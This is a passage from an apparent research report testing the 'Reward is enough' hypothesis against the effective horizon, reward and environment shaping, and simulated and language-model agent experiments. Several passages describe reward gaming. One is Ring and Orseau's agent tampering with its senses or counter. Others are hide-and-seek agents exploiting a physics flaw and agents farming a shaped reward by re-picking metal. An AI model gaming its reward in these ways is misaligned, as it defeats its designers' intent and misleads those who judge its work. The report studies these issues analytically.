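They start from a very simple algorithm. At the first step of a run, it tries every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions, follows each with random actions until the run ends, and does this $m$ times per sequence. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the highest average return, moves on to the next step, and starts again. With $A$ possible actions and runs of $T$ steps, the total number of steps is

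$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{H}, \qquad H = k + \log_A m$$

The *effective horizon* is the smallest $H$ that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy. In the worst case, the number of steps grows as $A^T$. If $H$ is much smaller than $T$, random behaviour reveals a lot about which action to take next.

In the corridor, a robot that turns correctly at the first junction and then moves at random finds the pebble once in $2^{19}$ runs. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of $2^{19}$ runs to detect that the first turn was right, and the effective horizon is about $1 + 19 = 20$, the full length of the corridor.

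The original corridor is hard to learn because it gives no credit for a partly correct sequence. Delay alone would not make it this hard. Suppose the robot earns 0.05 points for each correct turn, whatever mistakes it makes elsewhere, but receives them all at the end. Random behaviour then averages 0.525 points after a correct first turn and 0.475 after a wrong one. A single run varies by about 0.11 around its average, so the robot can almost always identify the better turn by comparing a hundred runs of each kind. The effective horizon in this version is less than 8.

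Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels of procedurally generated games, and 33 small grid worlds. A program listed every state and transition in each environment, and the largest had tens of millions of states. They then trained two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps per environment. PPO found the best policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

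In 104 of the 155 environments, the best action was always the one with the highest expected return if the agent acted randomly afterwards. PPO solved 80 of these 104 and only 15 of the other 51. Among the environments that each algorithm solved, the effective horizon had a rank correlation with learning time of 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. The two algorithms' learning times correlated with each other at 0.77. With the best cut-off, the effective horizon predicted with 86% accuracy whether an algorithm would solve an environment. Always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN.

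The worst case can be far from the usual one. For a task consisting of the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, a worst-case calculation puts the experience needed at about $10^{25}$ steps. But the task's effective horizon is at most 10.2, and both algorithms solved it in less than 1.5 million steps.

The effective horizon was less accurate at predicting how much reward shaping would help. In 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds, its predictions correlated with the actual changes in learning time at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The predictions of an older measure, which ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, correlated at 0.70 for DQN but only 0.20 for PPO. One possible reason is that the effective horizon compares total rewards over whole runs, which potential-based rewards may leave unchanged, while PPO and DQN also respond to rewards as they arrive.

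Computing the effective horizon also requires a complete table of the environment, and the measure doesn't account for *generalisation*, when an agent applies what it learned in one state to a similar one. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) address part of this in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They made the same 155 environments unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would be repeated. The simple algorithm then solved only 26. A version that uses a neural network to generalise across states solved 69, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. The neural-network version solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve.

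These results suggest that standard algorithms often succeed because the outcomes of random behaviour already indicate which actions are better. Whether they do depends on both the environment and the reward. At first, the pebble collector can learn to recognise and grasp pebbles because it occasionally picks one up while moving randomly about a beach. Building a corporation is more like the corridor, since renting an office and hiring staff bring in no pebbles until much else is in place.

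Abilities an agent already has can shorten the search. A robot that knows the first fifteen turns needs only about 32 random attempts to find the last five. An agent that can already trade and talk might likewise discover that it can pay helpers. But easy rewards can make better behaviour harder to find. If a wrong first turn in the corridor led to a tenth of a pebble, a robot that repeats whatever has earned a reward would soon turn that way every time and be even less likely to find the whole pebble. A beach with plenty of loose pebbles might similarly keep an agent from ever learning to quarry.

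### Help from the environment

Reward shaping puts the missing guidance into the reward, but the environment can provide it instead, with the reward still 1 point for the pebble and nothing else. If the robot starts at the sixteenth junction, it needs about 32 random attempts to learn the last five turns. If it then starts at the eleventh junction, it needs another 32 to learn the five before those, and so on. After four stages, or about 128 attempts, the robot can run the whole corridor.

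*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of help in experiments. In most research, a program resets the agent to a starting position after each attempt. Here each agent had a single long life without resets, like the continuous life Silver and colleagues imagine for an animal. The reward was sparse, with 100 points each time the agent completed its task.

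Four of the five tasks took place on a small grid where the agent saw only the squares around it. Depending on the task, it had to pick up an axe and then catch a deer, find food while avoiding predators, combine lettuce and carrots into a salad, or make an axe from wood and metal carried by workers. The fifth task was an existing test in which an agent collects green spheres and avoids red ones.

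Co-Reyes and colleagues changed the training environment in two ways. *Environment shaping* made it more helpful at the start. In the hunting task, for example, some deer walked towards the agent. Once it had eaten these, only deer that ran away were left, so the task became harder without anyone adjusting it. *Dynamism* made more things happen regardless of what the agent did, such as deer moving at random or vegetables growing in new places. The researchers then tested each agent on 100 versions of the original task, without either change, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

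Without help or resets, agents in the salad task often got stuck in corners and solved none of the test tasks, while with resets they solved 12%. Co-Reyes and colleagues report that, on a task they do not name, a dynamic environment raised success from 0% to 70% without resets and to 95% with them. But agents did worse when the probability of a random change was 0.5 per step than when it was 0.1.

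Measurements of an untrained agent suggest why the changes helped. In the axe-making task, an agent acting at random took 908 steps on average to earn its first reward. Dynamism reduced this to 657 steps and environment shaping to 407, although the times varied widely. Dynamism also spread the agent's experience over more situations. An extra reward for novelty did not have the same effect, and agents that received it still struggled to make the axe.

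The results also separate demand from learnability unusually well. The reward and the test tasks stayed the same while the training environment changed, so the improvement came from experience that made the same demand easier to meet, not from a greater demand in the test. For example, a deer that wanders at random during training can come within reach of an agent and provide its first meal, but it doesn't call for any new ability in a test where deer stand still.

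Environment shaping also did better than reward shaping in these experiments. One agent that received a point for picking up metal kept dropping it and picking it up again, and another picked up its axe and then stood still. But the added rewards were not potential-based, so the comparison shows the danger of careless reward shaping more than a general advantage of environment shaping. The worlds were also tiny, and the researchers designed the environment shaping themselves. They argue that nature often provides similar help, as when an animal eats fruit on the ground before it has to climb the tree.

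The next table compares kinds of help for the robot in the corridor. Each figure is based on a simple learner that can use the help.

| Help | Where it comes from | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | About 1,048,576 on average |
| 0.05 points for each right turn, paid at the end | Reward | About 4,000 |
| Potential-based rewards | Reward | At most 21 |
| Starting points that move back in four stages | Environment | About 128 on average |
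| Another robot that shows the way | Environment | 1 |

### Signals besides reward

Silver and colleagues anticipate the objection that reward might contain too little information for efficient learning. They reply that an agent can also use other signals. It can learn which observations tend to precede reward, then use these estimates to learn about still earlier observations. It can also learn to predict what it will observe and use the predictions to plan, or it can learn by watching other agents.

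In the corridor, estimates of future reward don't help until the robot has found the pebble once, because they are all zero until then. After that, a robot with a good memory already knows the way. Prediction doesn't help either, since nothing the robot sees before the end shows which turns are right. Only watching another robot would help, if that robot already knew the way or someone had taught it.

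Silver and colleagues have richer environments in mind, where prediction is more useful. An agent on a beach can learn how tides move stones before it needs the knowledge, and then plan around them. This is possible because the environment has regularities that connect to the reward. The environment also includes other agents, whose behaviour the agent can copy and who can pose new problems as they learn and compete. In this reply, Silver and colleagues therefore rely on a helpful environment to defend the claim that a simple reward is enough.

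Silver and colleagues also say that when experience is long or endless, learning is impossible without intermediate feedback from the reward. A point per pebble provides such feedback, but an equally innocuous reward of a single point for the millionth pebble would not, so an agent could not learn from it. Animals have an advantage because evolution has shaped hunger and pain, which give them feedback long before they reproduce.

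Silver and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have simplified the problem because efficient learning is difficult. They instead "accept the challenge head-on", but don't promise success. Their fourth premise therefore depends on future algorithms as well as on environments.

### What a trained agent pursues

Even when learning succeeds, the resulting agent may not be trying to get reward. Alex Turner, first author of the theorem about keeping options open, argues this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Turner disagrees with the many people who expect very capable trained agents to be reward optimizers.

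His argument rests on what reward does during training. An algorithm such as PPO lets the agent act, then adjusts its network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. The reward determines the size and direction of the adjustment, but the network does not have to receive the reward as an input or represent it. A robot that has learned the twenty turns this way will still make them if someone removes the pebble and the point after training.

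Suppose the agent must then choose between a pebble without a point and a point without a pebble. The two always came together in training, so its reward history doesn't determine which it will choose. It might go for the pebble, the point, or whatever lies at the end of a corridor.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the argument to algorithms like PPO, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* is a request for proofs or experiments that would settle a dispute with the writer Gwern, who maintains that a broad range of algorithms do make reward the target. AlphaZero is a harder case for Turner because it chooses every move by searching through the possible moves and comparing the rewards it predicts for them.

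The dispute affects how to read Silver and colleagues' claim that intelligence serves "the maximisation of reward". "Maximisation" can refer to the best policy, the training process, or the trained agent's goal. The premises about demand require only a best policy, and the premise about learning requires only a training process that raises the return far enough. None of these premises requires an agent that wants reward, so Turner's argument doesn't refute them. But it is a reason not to infer that an agent shaped by a pebble count has the goal of maximising that count.

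It also bears on the shortcuts that threatened the second premise. Ring and Orseau's idealised agent would work out in advance that tampering with its senses yields more reward, but the kind of learner Turner describes has to try the trick before training can reinforce it. If triggering the pebble counter by hand takes a long and unlikely sequence of actions, the agent may spend its whole life finding beaches and carrying stones. It would then acquire abilities it wouldn't have needed if it had found the best policy.

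Whether a learner finds the behaviour its environment demands depends partly on when learning stops. *Two notions of a goal* points out that training and acting are separate only in an agent whose training ends before it is deployed. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, does both at once. Silver and colleagues have this kind of agent in mind. If someone switched its reward from pebbles to seashells, it might keep collecting pebbles for a while out of habit, but it could then learn to collect shells if it picked them up often enough to notice the difference in reward.

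## Experiments with simulated agents

Researchers can test the first and fourth premises together by training agents with the same reward in several worlds. If a richer world requires an ability that a poorer world doesn't, and the learner is capable of learning it, the ability should appear only in the richer world. Several teams have tried this since 2017. Others have kept the world fixed and changed the reward, and the largest projects have varied both.

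### Obstacle courses

Engineers who want a simulated body to walk well usually adjust the reward by hand until they like the result. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess et al., 2017) instead kept the reward simple and made the terrain harder to cross. David Silver co-wrote the paper and was later first author on *Reward is enough*.

They trained three bodies: a two-legged walker confined to a vertical plane, a four-legged body and a humanoid. Each body had its own reward, which stayed the same on every terrain. The four-legged body received, at each step,

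$$r = v_x + 0.05\,n_z - 0.01\,\lVert u \rVert^2$$

Here $v_x$ is the agent's forward speed, $n_z$ runs from 1 when the agent is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and $u$ is the effort of its motors. A program built a new course for every episode, using obstacles such as hurdles, gaps, hills, walls and platforms hanging above the ground.

The walker and the four-legged body had no reward terms for jumping or turning. The walker still learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself, leap across gaps and crouch under platforms. The four-legged body learned to turn left and right around walls, and to distinguish obstacles it could climb from those it had to go around.

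The crouching is especially good evidence that the terrain mattered, because the walker's reward discouraged it. The walker earned 10 points per unit of forward speed but lost points whenever the height of its torso above its feet differed from 1.2. A crouch that lowered the torso by 0.5 therefore lost it half a point per step. Crouching had no benefit on open ground, but in front of a low platform, a walker that could neither crouch nor climb would stop moving and lose far more.

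Heess and colleagues also compared agents trained on flat ground with agents trained in a richer environment with hurdles. They tested both groups in conditions that neither had met, such as slippery ground, rubble, slopes and altered motor strength. The agents trained on hurdles did notably better in some of these tests. However, the comparison used representative policies, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

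The main confound is that varied terrain both requires an ability and makes it easier to learn. A beginner can clear a low hurdle by accident and then improve, but it would almost never clear a very tall one. To study the effect on learning, Heess and colleagues trained one walker on a random mixture of low and high hurdles and another on hurdles that grew taller along the course. The second walker improved faster when both were tested on the same easy and difficult courses, so the difference must come from how easy the training courses made it to learn.

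Training was much less reliable for the humanoid than for the other two bodies. Runs that differed only in their random starting point produced different gaits, some of them poor. The results also depended on the algorithm, the reward and the rule for ending an episode after a fall. On each terrain, some humanoids performed well, but a rich environment and a simple reward did not always produce good running.

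### Bodies that evolve

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, let the body change as well as the behaviour. They started each run with 576 random bodies, each with a spherical head and jointed cylindrical limbs. A new neural network learned to control each body over 5 million steps. The program then repeatedly picked four bodies at random, made a mutated copy of the one with the best final performance, and removed the oldest body from the population. A mutation could add or lengthen a limb, or change how far a joint bends. The copy inherited its parent's body but nothing the parent had learned.

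The team did three runs in each of three environments, and each run covered about 4,000 bodies over roughly ten generations. The first environment was flat, and the second had hills, steps and rubble. In the third, the agent had to push a box to a target across similar rough ground.

Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for them on eight other tasks, including running back and forth, climbing out of a hilly bowl and moving a ball to a target. Bodies from the box environment did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight. Bodies from rough ground did better than those from flat ground on five of the six tasks that tested agility or stability, but about equally well on the two that involved moving an object. When the controllers had only a fifth of the training time, bodies from both complex environments beat those from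 flat ground on all eight tasks, and by larger margins.

The box environment changed the reward as well as the surroundings, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. According to the preprint, Gupta and colleagues rewarded agents on both flat and rough ground for forward speed, minus a tiny penalty for effort. In the box environment, agents also earned points for approaching the box and for moving it closer to the target. One of the test tasks was to push a box up a slope for a similar reward, which gave an advantage to bodies that had evolved arms for pushing. Comparing flat ground with rough ground avoids this problem. In that comparison, the benefit of rough ground extended to moving objects only when the controllers had the shorter training time.

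The experiment also provides less evidence than 50 results per environment would suggest. Those results come from five training runs for each of ten bodies, but the ten bodies come from only three evolutionary runs. Some of the bodies may be closely related, in which case their results are not independent.

Gupta and colleagues call a body intelligent if it helps a controller learn new tasks faster and better. This report counts the body as part of the environment, so the experiment mostly concerns the fourth premise. A difficult world favoured bodies that made other behaviour easier to learn. The likely reason is that bodies evolved on rough ground were more often stable enough to stand without any control, and a stable body is easier to steer.

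The agents also showed a version of the Baldwin effect, in which evolution lets descendants learn more quickly what their ancestors learned slowly. In the preprint, Gupta and colleagues report that the average learning time of the best agents halved within ten generations, although selection depended only on performance at the end of learning. Learning times fell in all three environments, including the flat one, so this effect did not require a complex world.

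*DARLEI* (2023) uses the same family of bodies and the same kind of tournament, but needs less computing power because it simulates the agents on graphics processors. In all this work, selection depends on a reward that the researchers chose, whereas the populations discussed later have no reward.

### Opponents that create new problems

Someone had to design the hurdles, rubble and boxes in these worlds. An agent has nothing left to learn once it has mastered its environments, so researchers need many interesting ones, which are slow to make. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call this the "problem problem" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*.

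One example is a solitaire version of Go. A single player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones along the edge, and a player who has discovered this can't improve. If a second player places a white stone after every black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years. The first player's goal hasn't changed, so the added difficulty comes from the second player, who counts as part of the environment here.

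Leibo and colleagues use the word *autocurriculum* for a sequence of challenges that adapting agents create for one another. When one agent finds a good strategy, its opponent's old strategy stops working and the opponent has to find a new one, which may in turn cause trouble for the first agent. Each agent explores because its current behavior has become less valuable, even if it never deliberately tries anything new. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier connect such arms races to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which proposes that competition between species is a major driver of evolution.

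An autocurriculum doesn't always lead to greater skill. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock teaches its opponent to favour paper, which makes scissors the better choice, and then rock again. The players keep adapting without learning anything new. The same can happen in a complicated game if the agents forget how to beat old strategies. Successful programs therefore usually train against many earlier versions of themselves as well as the latest one.

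The best-known experiment with an autocurriculum is OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab an object or lock it in place so that the other team couldn't move it. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers had to stay still for the first 96. At each step after that, the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far from the playing area, but they received no points for touching a box or a ramp.

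The agents went through six stages:

| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a fort from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using a ramp to get into the fort | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the fort | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Climbing onto a box from a locked ramp and riding it to the fort | Seekers | About 380 million |
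| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later |

The demand for an ability changed with the opponents' behaviour, even though the rules stayed the same. While the hiders only ran away, a seeker gained little or nothing from knowing how to use a ramp. Once the hiders could shut themselves into a fort, a seeker without that skill would lose 144 points, one for each scored step, while a seeker that could get in at once would gain almost 144. The demand for using ramps, in the sense defined earlier, could therefore approach 288 points.

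One of the six stages depended on an oddity of the simulated physics. Agents could push themselves along even when their feet weren't on the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grab it and slide across the floor. Baker and colleagues hadn't expected this behavior, which shows that learning agents can exploit mistakes in the design of their environment.

The details of the world affected what Baker and colleagues' agents learned and how quickly. When the layout varied less randomly, fewer of the six stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes learned simpler tricks, such as carrying a box around as a shield. Seemingly small changes, such as the minimum number of long boxes or who could unlock them, could also greatly increase the experience the agents needed. This is some evidence against Silver and colleagues' suggestion that intelligence emerges whatever the specifics of the environment,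 at least for learners with limited time. But agents also learned to use tools in several other games that Baker and colleagues tried in place of hide-and-seek, which suggests that tool use doesn't depend entirely on the particular reward.

The main confound is that competition produced stronger opponents, matched each agent with opponents of about its own level, and made each team's reward depend on what the other team did. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

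Baker and colleagues also replaced the hide-and-seek reward with an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates itself. In the simplest version, an agent earned more for reaching situations it had rarely visited. When the program counted only the positions of the boxes, agents moved the boxes a lot. When it also counted speeds, rotations and the other agents, they moved the boxes much less, because almost any small change was now new. The choice of reward therefore made a large difference in a similar physical world, although the agents with the intrinsic reward had no opponents and started within a quarter of the playing area to leave them more to explore.

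To see whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything general, the researchers trained them further on five new tasks. They compared them with agents first trained with a curiosity reward and agents starting from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and putting boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at remembering how many boxes had disappeared behind a wall on each side.

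The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Hiders had built shelters in millions of games, yet agents with this experience learned the task slightly more slowly than agents that started with none. Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks had mixed their skills so that single skills were hard to reuse. An agent can therefore show impressive behaviour in a demanding environment without gaining skills it can easily apply elsewhere.

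### Curiosity without a goal

Other experiments test the role of the reward by replacing it while keeping the environment the same. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with curiosity as their only reward. The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two robot simulations and two mazes.

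An agent's curiosity reward was the error in its own predictions. After each action $a_t$, it compared the situation it had expected with the one that followed:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the image on the screen, $\phi$ condenses an image into a list of numbers, and $f$ is the agent's prediction of the next list. In a familiar room the predictions are good, so the reward is close to zero. In a new room they are worse, so the reward is larger. As the agent learns to predict the new room, the reward shrinks and the agent has to look for something else.

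The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because otherwise an agent could have learned to play well simply by staying alive. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent rewarded for each step it survives gets a high score.

The researchers measured performance by the games' scores, which the agents never saw. Curious agents outscored agents that acted at random in 70% of the Atari games when $\phi$ was a fixed random network, and in 75% when $\phi$ came from a network trained to work out which action had led from one image to the next. Random play is a weak baseline, but some agents did much better. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When two curious players met in Pong, their rallies became so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

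A curiosity-driven agent became good at Breakout without trying to win. It learned to keep the ball in play because hitting bricks leaves more complicated patterns, which are harder to predict. Losing the last ball restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. Survival was a useful sub-goal for curiosity as well as for the score, as we would expect from the third premise.

Because these results come from games, they offer only limited support for the idea that the reward hardly matters. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers arrange their worlds to lead players from one new thing to the next. In such a world, looking for surprises often earns points too. In games where it did not, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could score lower than random ones. Natural environments are not designed so that an animal looking for surprises will find food.

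Prediction error isn't an innocuous reward either. It isn't defined in terms of any ability, but researchers invented it to make agents explore. The study compares the games' rewards with this one carefully chosen alternative, rather than with a sample of the many simple rewards that the second premise is about.

Curiosity also made a large difference when the reward was rare. In a maze of nine rooms, an agent earned 1 point only when it reached the room farthest from its start. With this reward alone, it never found the goal. When the researchers added a curiosity reward, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. The route to the goal was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the added reward.

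The researchers then put a television in the maze and let the agent change its channel, which brought up a random picture each time. This can trap the agent, because its reward for prediction error shrinks in a corridor as it gets to know the place, but the television keeps providing that reward. If there were only two equally likely pictures, represented by the numbers 0 and 1, the best possible prediction would be 0.5, and the squared error would be 0.25 every time, however long the agent watched.

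The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually began to reach the goal consistently. It was harmful only in combination with a reward for surprise, as it didn't block the route or change the best way through the maze. It is therefore an example of the interactions between environment and reward introduced with the robot's corridor.

### Worlds and goals that change together

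The next large projects at DeepMind trained agents in vast collections of tasks. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional playgrounds and games to play in them. They define a task as

$$x = \big(w,\ (g_1, \dots, g_n),\ (\pi_2, \dots, \pi_n)\big)$$

The world $w$ consists of the landscape, its objects and the players' starting positions. Each player $i$ has a goal $g_i$, and $\pi_2$ to $\pi_n$ are the policies of the other players. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. A game lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes, and the player earns 1 point for every step on which its goal is met.

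In XLand, one goal can place very different demands on a player. A player that earns points for being near a purple sphere can stand still for the whole game if it starts beside the sphere. If the sphere is out of sight, the player has to search for it, and memory is useful when the landscape has many paths. If the sphere rolls, the player may have to intercept it. These cases illustrate the first premise well, though Stooke and colleagues use them to explain their design rather than as experimental results.

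The trained agents had played about 700,000 different games. When tested on new games, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag, they earned at least some reward on every task in the test set that people could solve. They often experimented with objects until they reached a state that satisfied the goal, and they sometimes used simple tools or cooperated. Earning some reward is a much weaker achievement than playing well, but the results of further training are more convincing. After 100 million more steps on a new task, or about half an hour of computing, the agents often did far better than before, while agents that started such tasks from scratch often failed completely.

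We can't tell from these gains whether the worlds or the goals were responsible, because both varied throughout training. The other players varied too, and each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the one before. Separating these effects would require training runs that vary one factor at a time.

XLand gives clearer evidence about the order in which an agent meets its tasks. Stooke and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of tasks wasn't enough. Their successful method kept changing the mixture to suit what the agents could currently do. Agents trained this way learned much more than agents given tasks sampled evenly from the same collection.

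DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team extended this work in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, had to discover each task's rules by trial and error, and could do so within a few attempts, about as quickly as people. The team credited a large and varied set of training tasks, a network with a long memory, and a method for choosing tasks at the limit of the agent's current ability. A richer set of tasks, a larger network and a longer memory each improved the results. But the richer set again increased the variety of worlds, rules and goals together.

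### Environments that improve the learner

People designed the learning algorithms for most of the agents described so far. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues used a program to discover the learning rule. David Silver and Satinder Singh, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, were also on this team. A population of agents used the same rule to learn in many environments, and the program kept adjusting the rule to increase the reward they collected.

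How well the rule worked depended on the set of environments used to discover it. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games outperformed existing rules on those games and worked well on others. The team then discovered a second rule on 103 environments, adding procedurally generated games and three-dimensional tasks. It was about as good as the first rule on Atari, but generally better on benchmarks that had not been used to discover either rule.

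In addition to requiring a behaviour or making it easier to find, a varied set of environments can produce a more capable learner that does better in other environments. However, each added environment came with its own reward, so the second rule had trained on more rewards as well as more environments. The added environments also differed in kind from the Atari games.

### What the learners needed

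Rough ground led agents to jump and crouch, and opponents led them to build forts and use ramps, although the rewards didn't specify any of these behaviours. This is good evidence for the first premise as it applies to movement and the use of objects. The evidence is weaker for perception. Heess and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues gave their agents the height of the ground or the positions of objects as numbers, so the agents didn't have to learn to recognise a hurdle or a box in an image.

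The experiments also provide little evidence about language, teaching or long-term planning. A game of hide-and-seek lasts 240 steps and an XLand game lasts two minutes, so neither requires an agent to plan for the next season, as a squirrel does when it stores food for winter.

The fourth premise holds up less well as a general claim. Agents learned the behavior their environments required when some easier version of the problem was within reach, such as a low hurdle or an opponent no better than themselves, or when an additional reward kept them exploring. Agents in Co-Reyes and colleagues' small grid worlds also depended on help during training. Computing power mattered as well. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues varied the number of ten-step chunks of experience used for each network update. The hiders learned to lock the ramps away with 32,000 or more chunks per update, but training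 never got that far with 16,000 or fewer, although the world, the rules and the opponents' possible strategies were the same.

Other agents are the most promising source of suitable problems in a world without a designer, because they improve as the learner does. But they need room to keep improving, and Baker and colleagues expected that agents in their world would probably never get beyond the six strategies, however long they played.

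## Experiments with language-model agents

The simulated agents described so far mostly started with random networks and had to learn nearly everything from their environments, whereas an agent built on a language model has already learned from text. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Developers often then train it to imitate examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, which comes last, the model attempts a task, such as finding a product in a simulated shop, and a program checks the result. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that the program often reports only success or failure at the end of an attempt. The reward therefore has much the same form across tasks, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and researchers have varied the environment far more than the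 reward.

A widely used algorithm, GRPO, learns from such rewards by comparing attempts. The model tries the same task several times, and an attempt with reward $R_i$ receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward of the group and $s$ is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the comparison gives no information and the model learns nothing from the task. Whether a task teaches a model anything therefore depends on what the model can already do.

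### More environments or more data

For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments by hand, each with one program that generates problems and another that checks the answers. The tasks include sorting a list of numbers, solving a Sudoku and finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. The model can't run code, so it has to work through each problem in words. Because every environment can generate an unlimited number of problems, the researchers could test the effect of variety separately from that of the amount of data.

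Researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Each larger set included all the smaller ones, and the rest of the training setup was identical. All four models did better on the unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. Training on an endless supply of sorting problems did not help as much as training on different kinds of problem.

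This is good evidence for variety, but Zeng and colleagues increased the variety of both environments and reward functions, as this report defines them. Moving from sorting to Sudoku changes both what the model reads and the rule for earning the point. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish between giving an agent more attempts, more tasks in the same world, and more worlds. They count a world as new only if an agent could tell it apart from the old one by acting in it. Unlike this report, they include feedback in the definition of an environment, so changing only the reward could also produce a new one.

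The environments in these experiments are also unlike natural ones such as a wood or a beach. The model reads a problem and writes an answer, and nothing in the world changes in between. We can therefore learn little from the results about exploring or acting, as they mainly concern reasoning.

In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues kept the environments and the checks the same and changed only the difficulty of the problems. Their method starts each environment at its easiest level and adds a harder one whenever the model gets at least 90% of the current hardest problems right. They compared this with fixed ranges of difficulty. The model mastered a low range and then stopped learning, while a high range had only a small share of problems at a useful level. In joint training on 256 environments, the hardest level the models reached varied by environment from 0 to 12. A fixed range from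 0 to 20 covered all of these levels but consistently gave worse results than the adaptive method. As with the hurdles that grew taller along the course, the improvement came from giving the model problems at a difficulty it could learn from.

Zeng and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 hours of processor time and continued training it in all 400 environments. Another 1,100 hours in these environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while another 3,600 hours of the original training raised it by 0.49 points. The two programmes also differed in their problems, how they checked answers and how they adjusted difficulty, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of environments.

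In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used cooperating programs built on language models to write environments in which an agent has to act. Each environment includes a database and tools for using it, such as one that lists hotels and another that books a room. The team produced 85 environments with 842 tools and trained models of three sizes on 50, 75 or all 85 environments. All three models did better on a benchmark of tool use over several turns of conversation when trained on more environments.

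Xu and colleagues report diminishing returns from adding environments, although their comparison isn't good evidence for this. Going from 50 environments to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten. If every new environment had helped equally, the first step would still have brought two and a half times the gain of the second.

The same team also ran one of the few experiments that change the reward while keeping the environments fixed. Their reward is

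$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

The first term of the reward measures how closely the agent's tool calls match a reference solution. The second checks whether the database ends up in the right state, and the third penalises long sequences of calls. With equal weight on the first two terms, a model with 4 billion parameters reached a peak accuracy of 41.38%. Using either term alone gave worse results. The first can penalise an agent for making two lookups in a different order from the reference solution, even when the order doesn't matter. The second doesn't show whether an agent looked up a flight when asked to, because a lookup leaves the database unchanged. The choice of reward thus affected what the model learned in the same 85 environments.

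More than two thirds of this model's improvement came before it received any reward. Its score on the tool-use benchmark rose from 33.5% to 44.25% after it learned to imitate example conversations, and then to 48.5% after reinforcement learning. The comparison between 50, 75 and 85 environments also combines the two kinds of training.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

Liu and colleagues asked which environment is best to train in when nobody knows where the agent will work. They used four: WebShop, a simulated online shop; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid; ALFWorld, a household described in text; and SciWorld, a similar simulation of a science laboratory. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time and tested it in the others, repeating each experiment three times.

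The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, and extensive reinforcement learning there didn't help. The researchers therefore trained it to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and its own attempts from ALFWorld and WebShop. The resulting model solved 18% of the SciWorld tasks, and reinforcement learning then added another 20 percentage points. SciWorld's tasks required the same behaviour throughout, but the model could learn it by trial and error only after the imitation training.

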